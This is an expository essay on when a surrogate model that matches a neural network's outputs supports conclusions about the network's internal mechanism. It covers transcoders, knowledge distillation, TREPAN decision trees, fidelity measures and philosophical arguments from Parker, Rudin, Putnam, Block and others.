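# When a Faithful Surrogate of a Neural Network Supports Claims About Its Mechanism

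## Surrogates of neural networks and the inference drawn from them

A surrogate of a neural network is a second model that researchers train to imitate the network they want to explain, called the target network, or part of it, and then study in its place. They do this because a trained network is hard to interpret. Its designers set up the learning process without specifying what the network would learn, and an engineer can print every number inside it without knowing how it reaches an answer. A surrogate can take a form that people can follow, such as a short equation or a layer in which only a few units respond to any one input. Researchers check that the surrogate's outputs nearly match the target network's, work out how the surrogate produces them, and report the result as a finding about the target network. That last step needs its own justification, and people disagree about what would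 count as one.

### Inside a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages called layers. In the simplest kind, each unit of a layer (a neuron) takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and passes it through a nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The multipliers in these sums are the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. The numbers that the neurons produce are called activations, and they depend on the input.

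Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each. Every layer updates these vectors in two moves. Attention carries information from one token's position to another, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP layer, works on each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard form of the MLP layer:

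MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the incoming vector, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is the nonlinear function. W₁ usually maps the vector to many more neurons than it has entries, and W₂ maps the result back to the original size. The network then adds this output to the vector it already had. Because each layer's output is added in this way, researchers can replace one MLP layer with something else and run the rest of the network as before.

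MLP layers are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One remedy is sparsity. A vector is sparse when nearly all its entries are zero. If only fifty of fifty thousand units respond to an input, a person can examine each of those fifty and look at what else activates it.

### Three kinds of surrogate

In knowledge distillation, engineers train one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They usually want a good predictor, not an explanation, but the student is still a surrogate of the whole teacher. It rarely matches the teacher perfectly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that even when students shared their teacher's design, agreement fell short of 100% on every dataset and at every training-set size. A surrogate of a whole network can also be far simpler than the original. In *Faithful to What?* (2025),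 a linear equation fitted to a network that estimates medical insurance costs matched the network with a score of 0.92, but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did. The small part of the network's behavior that the equation missed evidently included some of what made the network useful.

A transcoder replaces one component. It is a wide, sparsely active layer that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up an idea that others had proposed without exploring, and gave it this form:

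z(x) = ReLU(Ex + b)

TC(x) = Dz(x) + c

The encoder E turns the incoming vector x into a much longer vector z, whose entries are the activations of the transcoder's features. The decoder D turns z back into a vector of the original size, and b and c are constants. Training adjusts all four to make the following loss small:

Loss(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the MLP layer's output and the transcoder's. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse fit. The loss depends on the MLP layer's neurons and weights only through the layer's output, so training does not reward a transcoder for computing that output the way the MLP layer does.

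In return, researchers get features and connections they can read. Dunefsky and colleagues examined fifty random features from one transcoder, mixed with features from a rival method so that they could not tell the source, and found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder's fifty. At a given token, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number computed from the transcoders' weights alone. The same arithmetic, applied to the model's vocabulary, gives the tokens that most directly activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model, these included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to Polish and similar surnames.

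Later work has varied the design. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) added a linear path alongside the sparse features, which lowered the reconstruction error. In a cross-layer transcoder, features can write to all later MLP layers as well as their own. Swapping these trained imitations into the target network gives a replacement model. Barez and colleagues report that when every MLP layer of an 18-layer transformer was swapped out, the replacement model's top prediction agreed with the original's on only about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, researchers therefore add a correction to each layer equal to the imitation's error, and hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrections force the replacement model to match the original exactly on that prompt.

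Sometimes researchers cannot train a surrogate on the target's internals because only the company that owns the model can see them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that takes in text and puts out text by a hidden procedure. Researchers then study an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that the findings carry over. The open model serves as a surrogate even though no one trained it to match the closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how far this hope is justified, using eleven models from four families. They compared the models' confidence in their answers to a set of true-or-false reading questions, then deleted sentences from the prompts one at a time and compared how far each deletion moved that confidence. For the typical pair of models, one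 model's confidence accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, while the effects of the deletions on one accounted for 45% of the variation in their effects on the other. Two models can evidently agree on an answer while relying on different sentences to reach it.

### Measuring the match

Output fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target network's on a given set of inputs. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which both models rank the same answer first. It ignores the rest of each model's output. Suppose the target network gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the surrogate gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The models count as agreeing, even though the surrogate is much more confident.

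KL divergence picks this up. It compares the target's whole probability distribution p with the surrogate's distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the example, it is about 0.31, using natural logarithms.

Where the output is a vector and not a set of probabilities, as with a single MLP layer, the usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

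FVU = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

Here y is the target's output, ŷ is the surrogate's output, ȳ is the target's average output, and the sums run over the test inputs. A value of 0 means a perfect fit, and a value of 1 means the surrogate does no better than always giving the average. Dunefsky and colleagues also put the transcoder into the model and measured how much worse the whole model became at predicting the next token.

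Two networks that are both usually right will usually agree, so a surrogate can have a high agreement score without imitating the original network. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) controls for this by training another student on an unrelated teacher. If that student agrees with the original teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from general competence and is little evidence of imitation.

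It also matters which output the measure compares. A student has to match only the final answer, while a transcoder has to match the output of an MLP layer, which is an activation inside the target network. A replacement model with low error at every layer therefore closely matches the original at many intermediate points, not just on the final token. The measure still does not check the computation inside each MLP layer.

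### From the match to the mechanism

A system's mechanism, in the sense needed here, consists of the intermediate quantities it computes and the way it gets each from the others. The reasoning from surrogate to target network then takes three lines:

1. The surrogate matches the target network.
2. The surrogate works by mechanism M.
3. So the target network works by mechanism M.

Output measures support the first line, and reading the surrogate supports the second. The second is often easier to support because the surrogate was designed to be read. The conclusion follows only with a further premise, that the surrogate is mechanistically faithful, meaning that it reaches its outputs by the same mechanism as the target network. Sometimes a weaker premise, structural adequacy, is enough. It requires only that the inner organisation of the two correspond closely enough to support the particular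 claim at issue. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an explanation taken from a replacement model is primarily an explanation of the replacement, and that the substitution is easy to miss because the replacement is designed to be indistinguishable from the target on the chosen measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) give reason for this worry in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which found that many transcoder features have no stable counterpart in the MLP layer they imitate.

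Papers seldom state the inference outright. It tends to be implicit in a remark about fidelity, as in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI agents that store facts between conversations. These agents extract facts ("Write"), decide whether to add, change or delete stored ones ("Manage"), and answer questions from the store ("Read"). Mao and colleagues used transcoders to look for the features behind each operation in language models of several sizes. In the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, switching off the ten leading Manage features clearly changed the output, but switching off the leading Write or Read features had no detectable effect. They concluded that small models can manage memories before they can reliably extract or use them.

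A rival explanation is that the smallest model's transcoders were poor and missed the Write and Read features. The study cites a 98.7% match between the replacement model's top token and the original's as "ruling out decomposition quality as an explanation". That is 148 matches on 150 prompts, fifty for each operation, with an average KL divergence of 0.0004. But a match on the next token is a test of the transcoders' outputs, and the rival explanation concerns how the transcoders divide up the work. If they spread across hundreds of features something that the network does compactly, switching off ten features will change little, however good the match. The replacement model used for tracing also includes the correction terms described above, and it is unclear from the account of the fidelity test whether they were included there too. If they were, near-perfect agreement was guaranteed whatever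 the quality of the transcoders. Mao and colleagues acknowledge, among their limitations, that their causal claims hold only so far as the transcoders faithfully decompose the MLP computation.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, draw a similar inference about FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. They trained 32 transcoders for the model and swapped all of them in at once, without corrections. Over 512 prompts, the compressed outputs that the model decodes into images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. Side-by-side images for ten prompts show the same composition and object placement, with differences in texture and fine detail. They conclude that the transcoders are "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis" because the altered model "generates qualitatively the same images". At the end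 of training, the transcoders for the image half of the model still left between 4% and 30% of the variance unexplained. Even identical images, though, would not establish that the altered model produces them by the same steps, which are what circuit analysis studies.

*DifFRACT* also supports its case with interventions on the original model, in which Mazur and colleagues changed an internal quantity and observed the downstream effects. Their transcoder graphs indicated that text features matter mostly at the start of the four steps in which the model builds an image. When they suppressed the features for "cat" during the first two steps, the cat disappeared from 72% of the images. The same suppression during the last two steps never removed it. These interventions provide evidence about the target network itself that no comparison of finished images could supply.

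### One sum, two mechanisms

Two simple programs with known mechanisms compute the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. One uses a loop that starts a running total at zero and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. The other uses the formula n(n+1)/2. For n = 4, both return 10. The loop's total passes through 1, 3, 6 and 10, while the formula program computes 4 + 1 = 5, then 4 × 5 = 20, and halves it.

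If the loop is the target and the formula is its surrogate, the agreement rate is 100% for every whole number n, and the fraction of variance unexplained is zero. The surrogate multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the product. It would be false to conclude that the target does the same, and further testing on whole numbers would never reveal the error. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes the same possibility for scientific models, where one model shares the structure of the thing it represents and another computes identical results with a different structure.

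An intervention distinguishes the two programs. Adding 1 to the loop's total after its third step changes 6 to 7, and the loop then returns 11. The same change can't be made to the formula's program because none of its quantities represents the sum of the first three numbers. Adding 1 to its intermediate values gives different results, 12 if the 5 is changed and 10.5 if the 20 is changed.

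## The view that matching outputs can be enough

Someone who only wants the sum of the first hundred whole numbers can use a formula instead of a loop that adds them one by one, because both give the same answer. On the pragmatic view, many questions about neural networks are similar, and people should judge a surrogate by whether it serves a stated purpose. If that purpose concerns only the network's behavior, a close match in outputs may be enough.

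### Adequacy for a purpose

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker defends a general form of this view. Scientists usually know that some of a model's assumptions are false, so she thinks they should test whether the model is adequate for a purpose rather than whether it is true. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, and adequate in a context of use if using it in situations of that type is very likely to achieve the purpose. A surrogate used on new inputs needs to be adequate in a context of use, because a single success may be luck.

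The context includes the model's users, their method and their circumstances. Parker gives the example of a very accurate model whose equations are so complex that its users cannot find the explanation in them. By this standard, a network is a poor explanation of itself, even though it matches its own outputs perfectly. A cruder surrogate can be a better one. Adequacy also varies with the purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract, describes how climate scientists excluded some models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

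The most direct test is to try the model on a sample of the uses that matter. In science this is often impossible. For example, researchers need to know whether a simulation of drifting radioactive material is accurate before a reactor leaks. Researchers who study a neural network can often run it on any input they like and compare its outputs with the surrogate's, but they may still not know what to test for. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor test when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. The same difficulty could arise when one group trains a surrogate and releases it for others to study.

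### A decision tree in place of a network

An early surrogate, from the mid-1990s, fits the pragmatic view well. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented an algorithm called TREPAN that turns a trained network into a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input that ends in an answer. TREPAN never uses the network's weights or activations. It runs the network on many inputs, records the answers, and picks the questions that best separate inputs with different answers. To decide which branch to extend next, it gives the end of each branch, n, a score:

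score(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that reach n, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. The algorithm therefore starts with the node where another question could remove the most disagreement. If a branch has too few training examples, TREPAN generates more inputs by drawing a random value for each feature, and has the network classify those too.

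Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four tasks. For comparison, they also used C4.5, a standard algorithm, to learn trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | Extracted tree accuracy | Extracted tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
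| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees had only about ten branching points each. They were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, though the difference on the promoters task was not statistically significant. On that task, the extracted tree matched the correct answers more often than it matched the network it was supposed to imitate.

Craven and Shavlik wanted trees to help people decide whether to trust a network, and perhaps to reveal unnoticed relationships in the data. Neither purpose requires the network to work like a tree. They point out that their algorithm, TREPAN, could also be used on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which answers by looking up the most similar stored examples. If such a classifier gave the same answers as a network, TREPAN could extract the same tree from both.

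The purpose also determines which inputs to test. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for extracting rule lists, reports fidelity separately for the cases that the network got wrong, because people often use explanations for debugging. Overall fidelity can be useless for that purpose. If a network is right 95% of the time, a surrogate that was always right would agree with it on 95% of cases but on none of its mistakes.

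### What the view permits and what it gives up

Suppose a bank uses a network to approve or refuse loans, and a short decision tree agrees with it on 96% of a large random sample of applications. The bank can use the tree to predict the network's decisions on further applications from the same population, and should expect about 4% of the predictions to be wrong. An auditor can use the tree to describe patterns in the decisions, such as a high refusal rate among applicants under 25, after checking that the disagreements are not concentrated in that group. The tree can also support a claim about which inputs matter, for example that a smaller debt would have turned a particular refusal into an approval. Because that claim is about an altered application, the auditor has to check that the tree and the network also agree on altered applications.

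The same evidence does not support the claim that the network compares debt with income at some intermediate step, as the tree does. Nor does it support predictions about what would happen if an engineer removed a neuron, or about kinds of application that were missing from the sample. On the pragmatic view, such claims serve a different purpose and need different evidence. Parker allows that the goal may be to predict something correctly and "for roughly the right reasons", in which case a model that is right only because its errors cancel would be inadequate, however good its predictions. Matching outputs can therefore be enough only when the purpose does not involve the mechanism.

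Another philosopher, Páez (2020), argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that people can understand something through a literally false representation, but he asks for more than matching outputs. A subway map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, which makes it easier to use, but it must have the correct lines, stations and intersections. Páez recommends surrogates of opaque models on the same grounds, provided that they are as faithful as possible and that their users know where they break down. He rejects accounts that only relate a model's inputs to its outputs, because they leave people trusting the model as they would an oracle, with no way to tell whether the patterns it has learned will hold in new data. The subway example supports this stricter demand. The map works because its connections match those of the railway, but a decision tree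 with the right outputs may have no part that corresponds to anything inside the network.

### Matching the network and matching the world

People can misread a fidelity score even when they care only about outputs. In *Faithful to What?*, Jackson Eshbaugh fitted linear equations to three networks and measured each fit with a linearity score, λ(f). For a network f, this score is one minus the fraction of variance in its outputs that the best-fitting linear equation leaves unexplained, so 1 is a perfect fit. One network had learned the curve y = x sin(x) almost perfectly but scored −0.01, because no straight line comes close to that curve.

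The network for medical insurance costs scored 0.92. As a baseline, Eshbaugh also fitted a linear equation, as simple as the surrogate, directly to the actual costs. The baseline accounted for 78% of the variation in costs, the network for 87%, and the surrogate for 67%. The surrogate closely matched the network but predicted costs less accurately than the baseline.

The baseline is the linear equation that best fits the costs, so no linear surrogate can beat it on the same data, and a surrogate that copies the network also copies some of the network's errors. The size of the surrogate's extra error is harder to explain. If Eshbaugh had fitted and scored everything on the same data, this extra error would equal the part of the network's error that a linear equation could have corrected. That part would be 11 of the network's 13 percentage points, which would be strange for a well-trained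 network. Differences between training and test data, or details of the fitting, probably contributed.

The third network estimated California house prices after training on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate copied the network about equally well in that range and in the top tenth of incomes, with a linearity score of about 0.65 in both, but the score fell to 0.29 in the bottom tenth. The surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 smaller in the top tenth, where the network was much worse at predicting prices. A surrogate like this can still be useful for predicting the network, but its fidelity is no reason to trust what it implies about house prices.

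### Students that fall short of their teachers

The pragmatic view is useful only if researchers can get the outputs to match, and training often fails to achieve this, as Samuel Stanton and colleagues documented in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). A student network agreed with its teacher, a small handwritten-digit classifier of the same design, on more than 99% of test images. With larger networks classifying photographs into 100 categories, the highest agreement in a comparison of training methods was 86%, for a student of five teachers combined. Students of unrelated teachers often reached nearly the same agreement.

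The students failed to match their teachers mainly because training did not find the solution. Limited capacity could not fully explain the failure, since students with exactly their teacher's design fell short too. More varied training images helped only a little. In one experiment, a student still agreed with its teacher on only 83% of the training images after 5,000 passes through them. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. The student settled on a different solution when the blend contained 25% of the teacher's weights, but matched the teacher almost completely at 37.5%.

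Since then, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* has found that on small datasets the gain in accuracy from distillation rises with the student's agreement with the teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) ran a larger study, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, with over 4,000 models trained on images, sound and text. There, however, the largest gains in accuracy often came from a control that replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every answer, which contain no information about the teacher. Real teachers did make some students more like them, but the effect was often marginal and varied between datasets. Where it was substantial, agreement tended to rise more on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers.

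Some of that imbalance is expected, because two accurate networks already agree on most of the inputs that one of them gets right. Whether it matters depends on what the student is for. The inherited mistakes are a drawback for a company that wants a small, accurate model, but an auditor needs them to study how the teacher fails. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) similarly recommends that developers report what a student has lost that matters for its intended use, and that they not treat a retained benchmark score as sufficient evidence of success.

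### Inputs unlike the test set

A surrogate can match a network's outputs almost perfectly on one set of inputs and fail to match them on another. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To do this, a model has to find the most recent bracket still open. The second attention layer did so by comparing vectors, and Friedman and colleagues simplified the model by reducing these vectors to as few as four dimensions. On patterns of opening and closing that had appeared in training, the simplified model gave the same answers as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original still answered almost perfectly, but the simplified model diverged from it considerably. The simplified vectors seem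 to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed for harder cases.

Friedman and colleagues also tried making the layer attend only to its single highest-scoring bracket. This simplification erred in the opposite direction. It did slightly better than the original model on nesting deeper than any in training, so it would have overestimated the original's performance. In tests on models trained to complete Java code, simplified versions matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on more deeply nested Java. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

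A fidelity score therefore means little without a description of the inputs used to measure it. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of surrogates for computer simulations, likewise treats explanations drawn from a surrogate as conditional on its accuracy and domain of validity. A pragmatist can accept this and state the domain. This limits the surrogate's usefulness, because people often want to understand a network so that they can predict what it will do in untested situations. They can check the surrogate's predictions by running the network on the new inputs, but if they can do that for every input, they don't need the surrogate to make predictions.

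### The same answer on different evidence

Finding which inputs matter is one of the purposes that seem to need no shared mechanism. The comparison of eleven language models by Chlenski and colleagues tests how far agreement on answers helps with it. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. For each question, Chlenski and colleagues took the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two possible answers, called the log-odds, and defined four levels of fidelity:

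- Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds.
- Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the changes in their log-odds when the same piece of text is deleted from the prompt.
- Mechanistic fidelity compares internal signals, such as attention patterns or how far the deletion moves an internal vector.
- Cross-level fidelity measures how well the surrogate's internal signals predict the target's attributions.

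Deleting single words instead of whole sentences left median prediction fidelity at 0.72 but lowered median attribution fidelity from 0.45 to 0.17. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons across several sets of questions.

Much of the gap comes from pooling different questions. Two models that both lean towards "true" on true statements and "false" on false ones will have correlated log-odds, even if their levels of confidence within each group are unrelated. Among true statements, the sentence-level medians were 0.498 for prediction fidelity and 0.428 for attribution fidelity. Among false ones, they were 0.407 and 0.429. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity was more than 0.5 and prediction fidelity was about 0.2, though this restriction narrows the range of log-odds, which tends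 to lower their correlation. Prediction fidelity can thus overstate how closely two models match even in their confidence.

Internal signals were sometimes worse evidence than outputs. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median of 0.904, but a surrogate's attention was almost useless for identifying which sentences mattered to the target (0.002). Deleting sentences from the surrogate's prompt worked much better in some cases. When one sentence strongly supported the answer of Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, the sentence that mattered most to Qwen also mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a simple count of shared words. On the remaining prompts, the two models' top sentences matched 47% of the time. Qwen is therefore a fairly good guide to GPT-4o in a context that researchers can recognise in advance, which is the kind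 of adequacy Parker describes.

Deleting a sentence from a prompt and recording the new answer still tests outputs. These results count against testing surrogates only on ordinary prompts, and a pragmatist can respond by adding altered prompts to the test.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against using surrogates to explain models in high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment. A perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, she reasons, so nobody would need the original. Any other surrogate must disagree with the model on some inputs, and its explanations for those inputs are wrong. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and a person who cannot tell which ones cannot trust any of them.

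The pragmatist replies that how much error is acceptable depends on the use. Páez borrows a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that a model can be "true enough" if it departs from the truth only in ways, or in cases, that do not matter for its purpose. A 10% error rate may be acceptable in a summary of ten thousand decisions but unacceptable in an explanation to one defendant. Anyone who can run the original model can check whether the surrogate gives the same answer in an individual case, and discard the surrogate's explanation if it does not.

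That check does not catch a surrogate that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, and this part of Rudin's objection is harder to answer. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, an explanation can be wrong even where its outputs match the original model's, and the 10% of cases in her earlier argument where the outputs differ is only the minimum share that the explanation gets wrong.

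Better tests of outputs can address part of this problem. Whether a model responds to a given input is a fact about its outputs, so a tester can establish it by changing that input while holding the others fixed, without examining the model's internals. Ordinary data often cannot show this because the inputs vary together. TREPAN's invented inputs help because it draws each feature separately, which breaks up such correlations. But the tester must be able to run the model on inputs of their choice, and the owner of a proprietary tool may not allow that.

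Rudin proposes calling these surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A pragmatist can accept the name, since matching outputs support only a summary of that kind. The two still disagree about whether a summary is good enough when someone's liberty depends on the decision. Rudin would replace the opaque model with one that people can read, and reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. Where such a model exists, it removes the need for a surrogate, but it does not explain how an opaque model already in use reached its past decisions.

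## The objection that different mechanisms give the same outputs

A pragmatist can accept that matching outputs do not reveal a mechanism, and make no claims about mechanisms. Researchers who do want to make such claims face an older objection from the philosophy of mind, based on multiple realizability, the thesis that different mechanisms can produce the same function or behavior. If the thesis holds for neural networks, a surrogate could match its target's output on every input and still work differently.

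### One function, many bodies

In the 1960s some philosophers held that each mental state, such as pain, is a particular physical state of the brain. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Hilary Putnam replied that this theory requires a physical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The theory must also hold for every other mental state, so it fails if even one, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that one does. He conceded that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice, as with the eyes of octopuses and mammals, which are almost identical in structure although they evolved from different kinds of cells.

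In *Special Sciences*, Jerry Fodor (1974) extended the point beyond psychology. An economic law about monetary exchange covers handing over strings of wampum, paying with dollar bills and signing checks. A physical description of all these events would be "wildly disjunctive", a list of unrelated cases joined by "or". Fodor thought nervous systems might likewise achieve one psychological end by many neurological means.

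These examples show one function with several physical bases, which is not quite the problem for a surrogate, because moving a network to a different brand of chip changes its physical basis but not its mechanism. Putnam's notion of functional organisation is similar to mechanism. It is a table that gives, for each internal state and set of sensory inputs, the probabilities of the next state and of each output. Surrogates get some support from his remark that similar behavior in two systems is at least some reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details.

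The objection therefore needs cases in which the organization differs too. Putnam describes two animals whose motor nerves have all been cut. Neither can move, so they behave identically, but only one has intact pain fibers and feels pain. He considers only outward behavior, not what would happen if someone operated on the animals' brains.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives a more thorough example. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that could be typed in an hour with one party replying sensibly throughout. A judge types sentence A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine can continue like this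 for the whole hour and reply sensibly to anything. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

He claims only that at least one kind of processing can produce intelligent behavior without intelligence. If Martians talked and behaved as people do but processed information differently, he would still call them intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processing. This dispute doesn't matter for surrogates, because either way the machine works by searching a list, and its half of a conversation would not reveal that.

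The size of the machine's list is a more serious problem. Block considers an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition of intelligence. That reply doesn't apply to someone studying an actual network, who can rule out the list because no real network has room for it. But doing so relies on the network's size, which is a fact about its insides, as well as its outputs. Block makes the same point against critics who would require an intelligent system to avoid a search that grows exponentially. Their requirement concerns internal processing, so they concede his thesis that intelligence depends on more than behavior.

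Size doesn't rule out every rival mechanism either. Block also imagines a computer that reproduces a person's replies by calculating how every particle in the person's body moves. It would reuse the same equations, so it wouldn't need an astronomically long list for an hour's conversation.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find the disputed inference in neuroscience research that compares artificial networks with brain scans. Much of the reasoning there appears to rest on the rule that if a network's activity correlates with human data, the network does what humans do. Guest and Martin think nobody would defend this rule if it were stated explicitly. The defensible rule is the converse, that if a network does what humans do, its activity should correlate with human data. Concluding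 from a correlation that the network works as people do therefore commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained.

Guest and Martin illustrate the error with two clocks that look the same from outside, one clockwork and one digital. Anyone can read the time from either, but someone who studied the clockwork one and reasoned by analogy would conclude that the digital one needs winding. They also point out that researchers apply the rule selectively. Small changes to an image, invisible to people, can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Under the rule, a network that fails where people don't should not correlate with human data at all. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs adjusting, so they count a match in its favor but hardly hold a failure against it.

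Science rarely proceeds by deduction, and Guest and Martin allow that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as this fallacy. It can work when there are good rival explanations to compare. Bayes' rule shows what the comparison depends on. Let S be the hypothesis that surrogate and target share a mechanism, D the hypothesis that they do not, and M the observed match:

P(S|M) / P(D|M) = [P(S) / P(D)] × [P(M|S) / P(M|D)]

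The last factor measures how strongly the match favors a shared mechanism. Engineers train a surrogate until its outputs match, and a flexible enough surrogate will probably match whether or not it shares the network's mechanism. P(M|D) is then nearly as large as P(M|S), so the factor is close to 1 and the match barely changes the odds. A match that the surrogate was not trained to produce can be much stronger evidence.

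The whole objection, applied to surrogates, runs as follows:

1. Two systems can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms.
2. Output fidelity depends only on outputs.
3. So a surrogate that shares the target network's mechanism and one that does not can have equally high output fidelity, even perfect fidelity.
4. Evidence that would be the same whether or not a claim were true cannot establish the claim.
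5. So output fidelity cannot, by itself, establish that a surrogate shares the target network's mechanism.

A loop and a formula can both add the numbers from 1 to n, so different mechanisms can give the same outputs. For some kinds of network, theorems show that the outputs on every possible input determine the weights, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the neurons. But these theorems apply only among networks of a specified design, and a surrogate usually has a different design from the network it imitates. The objection concludes only that matching outputs are not enough by themselves, so other evidence could still support a claim about mechanism.

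### From a model to the world

Nick Oh and Helen Jin make a related argument about scientific discovery in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Scientists train a network on data about some phenomenon, explain the network, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin write this as a chain:

f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the true function from inputs to outcomes in the world, h* is the trained network that approximates f, and g* is an explanation of the network, such as a map of the image regions that influenced its answer. Scientists check that the network is reliable (its predictions match the outcomes) and that the explanation is faithful (it correctly describes the network).

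Faithfulness supports a description of the network, and reliability gives scientists a reason to believe the network's predictions. But scientists want a reason to believe that the phenomenon itself is organised as the explanation describes, and Oh and Jin argue that faithfulness and reliability cannot provide one, even together. Scientists measure reliability from outcomes and faithfulness from the network. Neither measurement includes the causes at work in the phenomenon, so even perfect scores would not provide that reason.

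The argument has three cases. In the first, a misleading feature works in the training data and fails elsewhere. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the images and on the markers that label a patient's left or right side. A test confirmed that the markers mattered, since swapping them between a positive and a negative image changed the output much more than swapping random patches of equal size. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations did not distinguish the markers from real signs of disease. To do that, researchers needed to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

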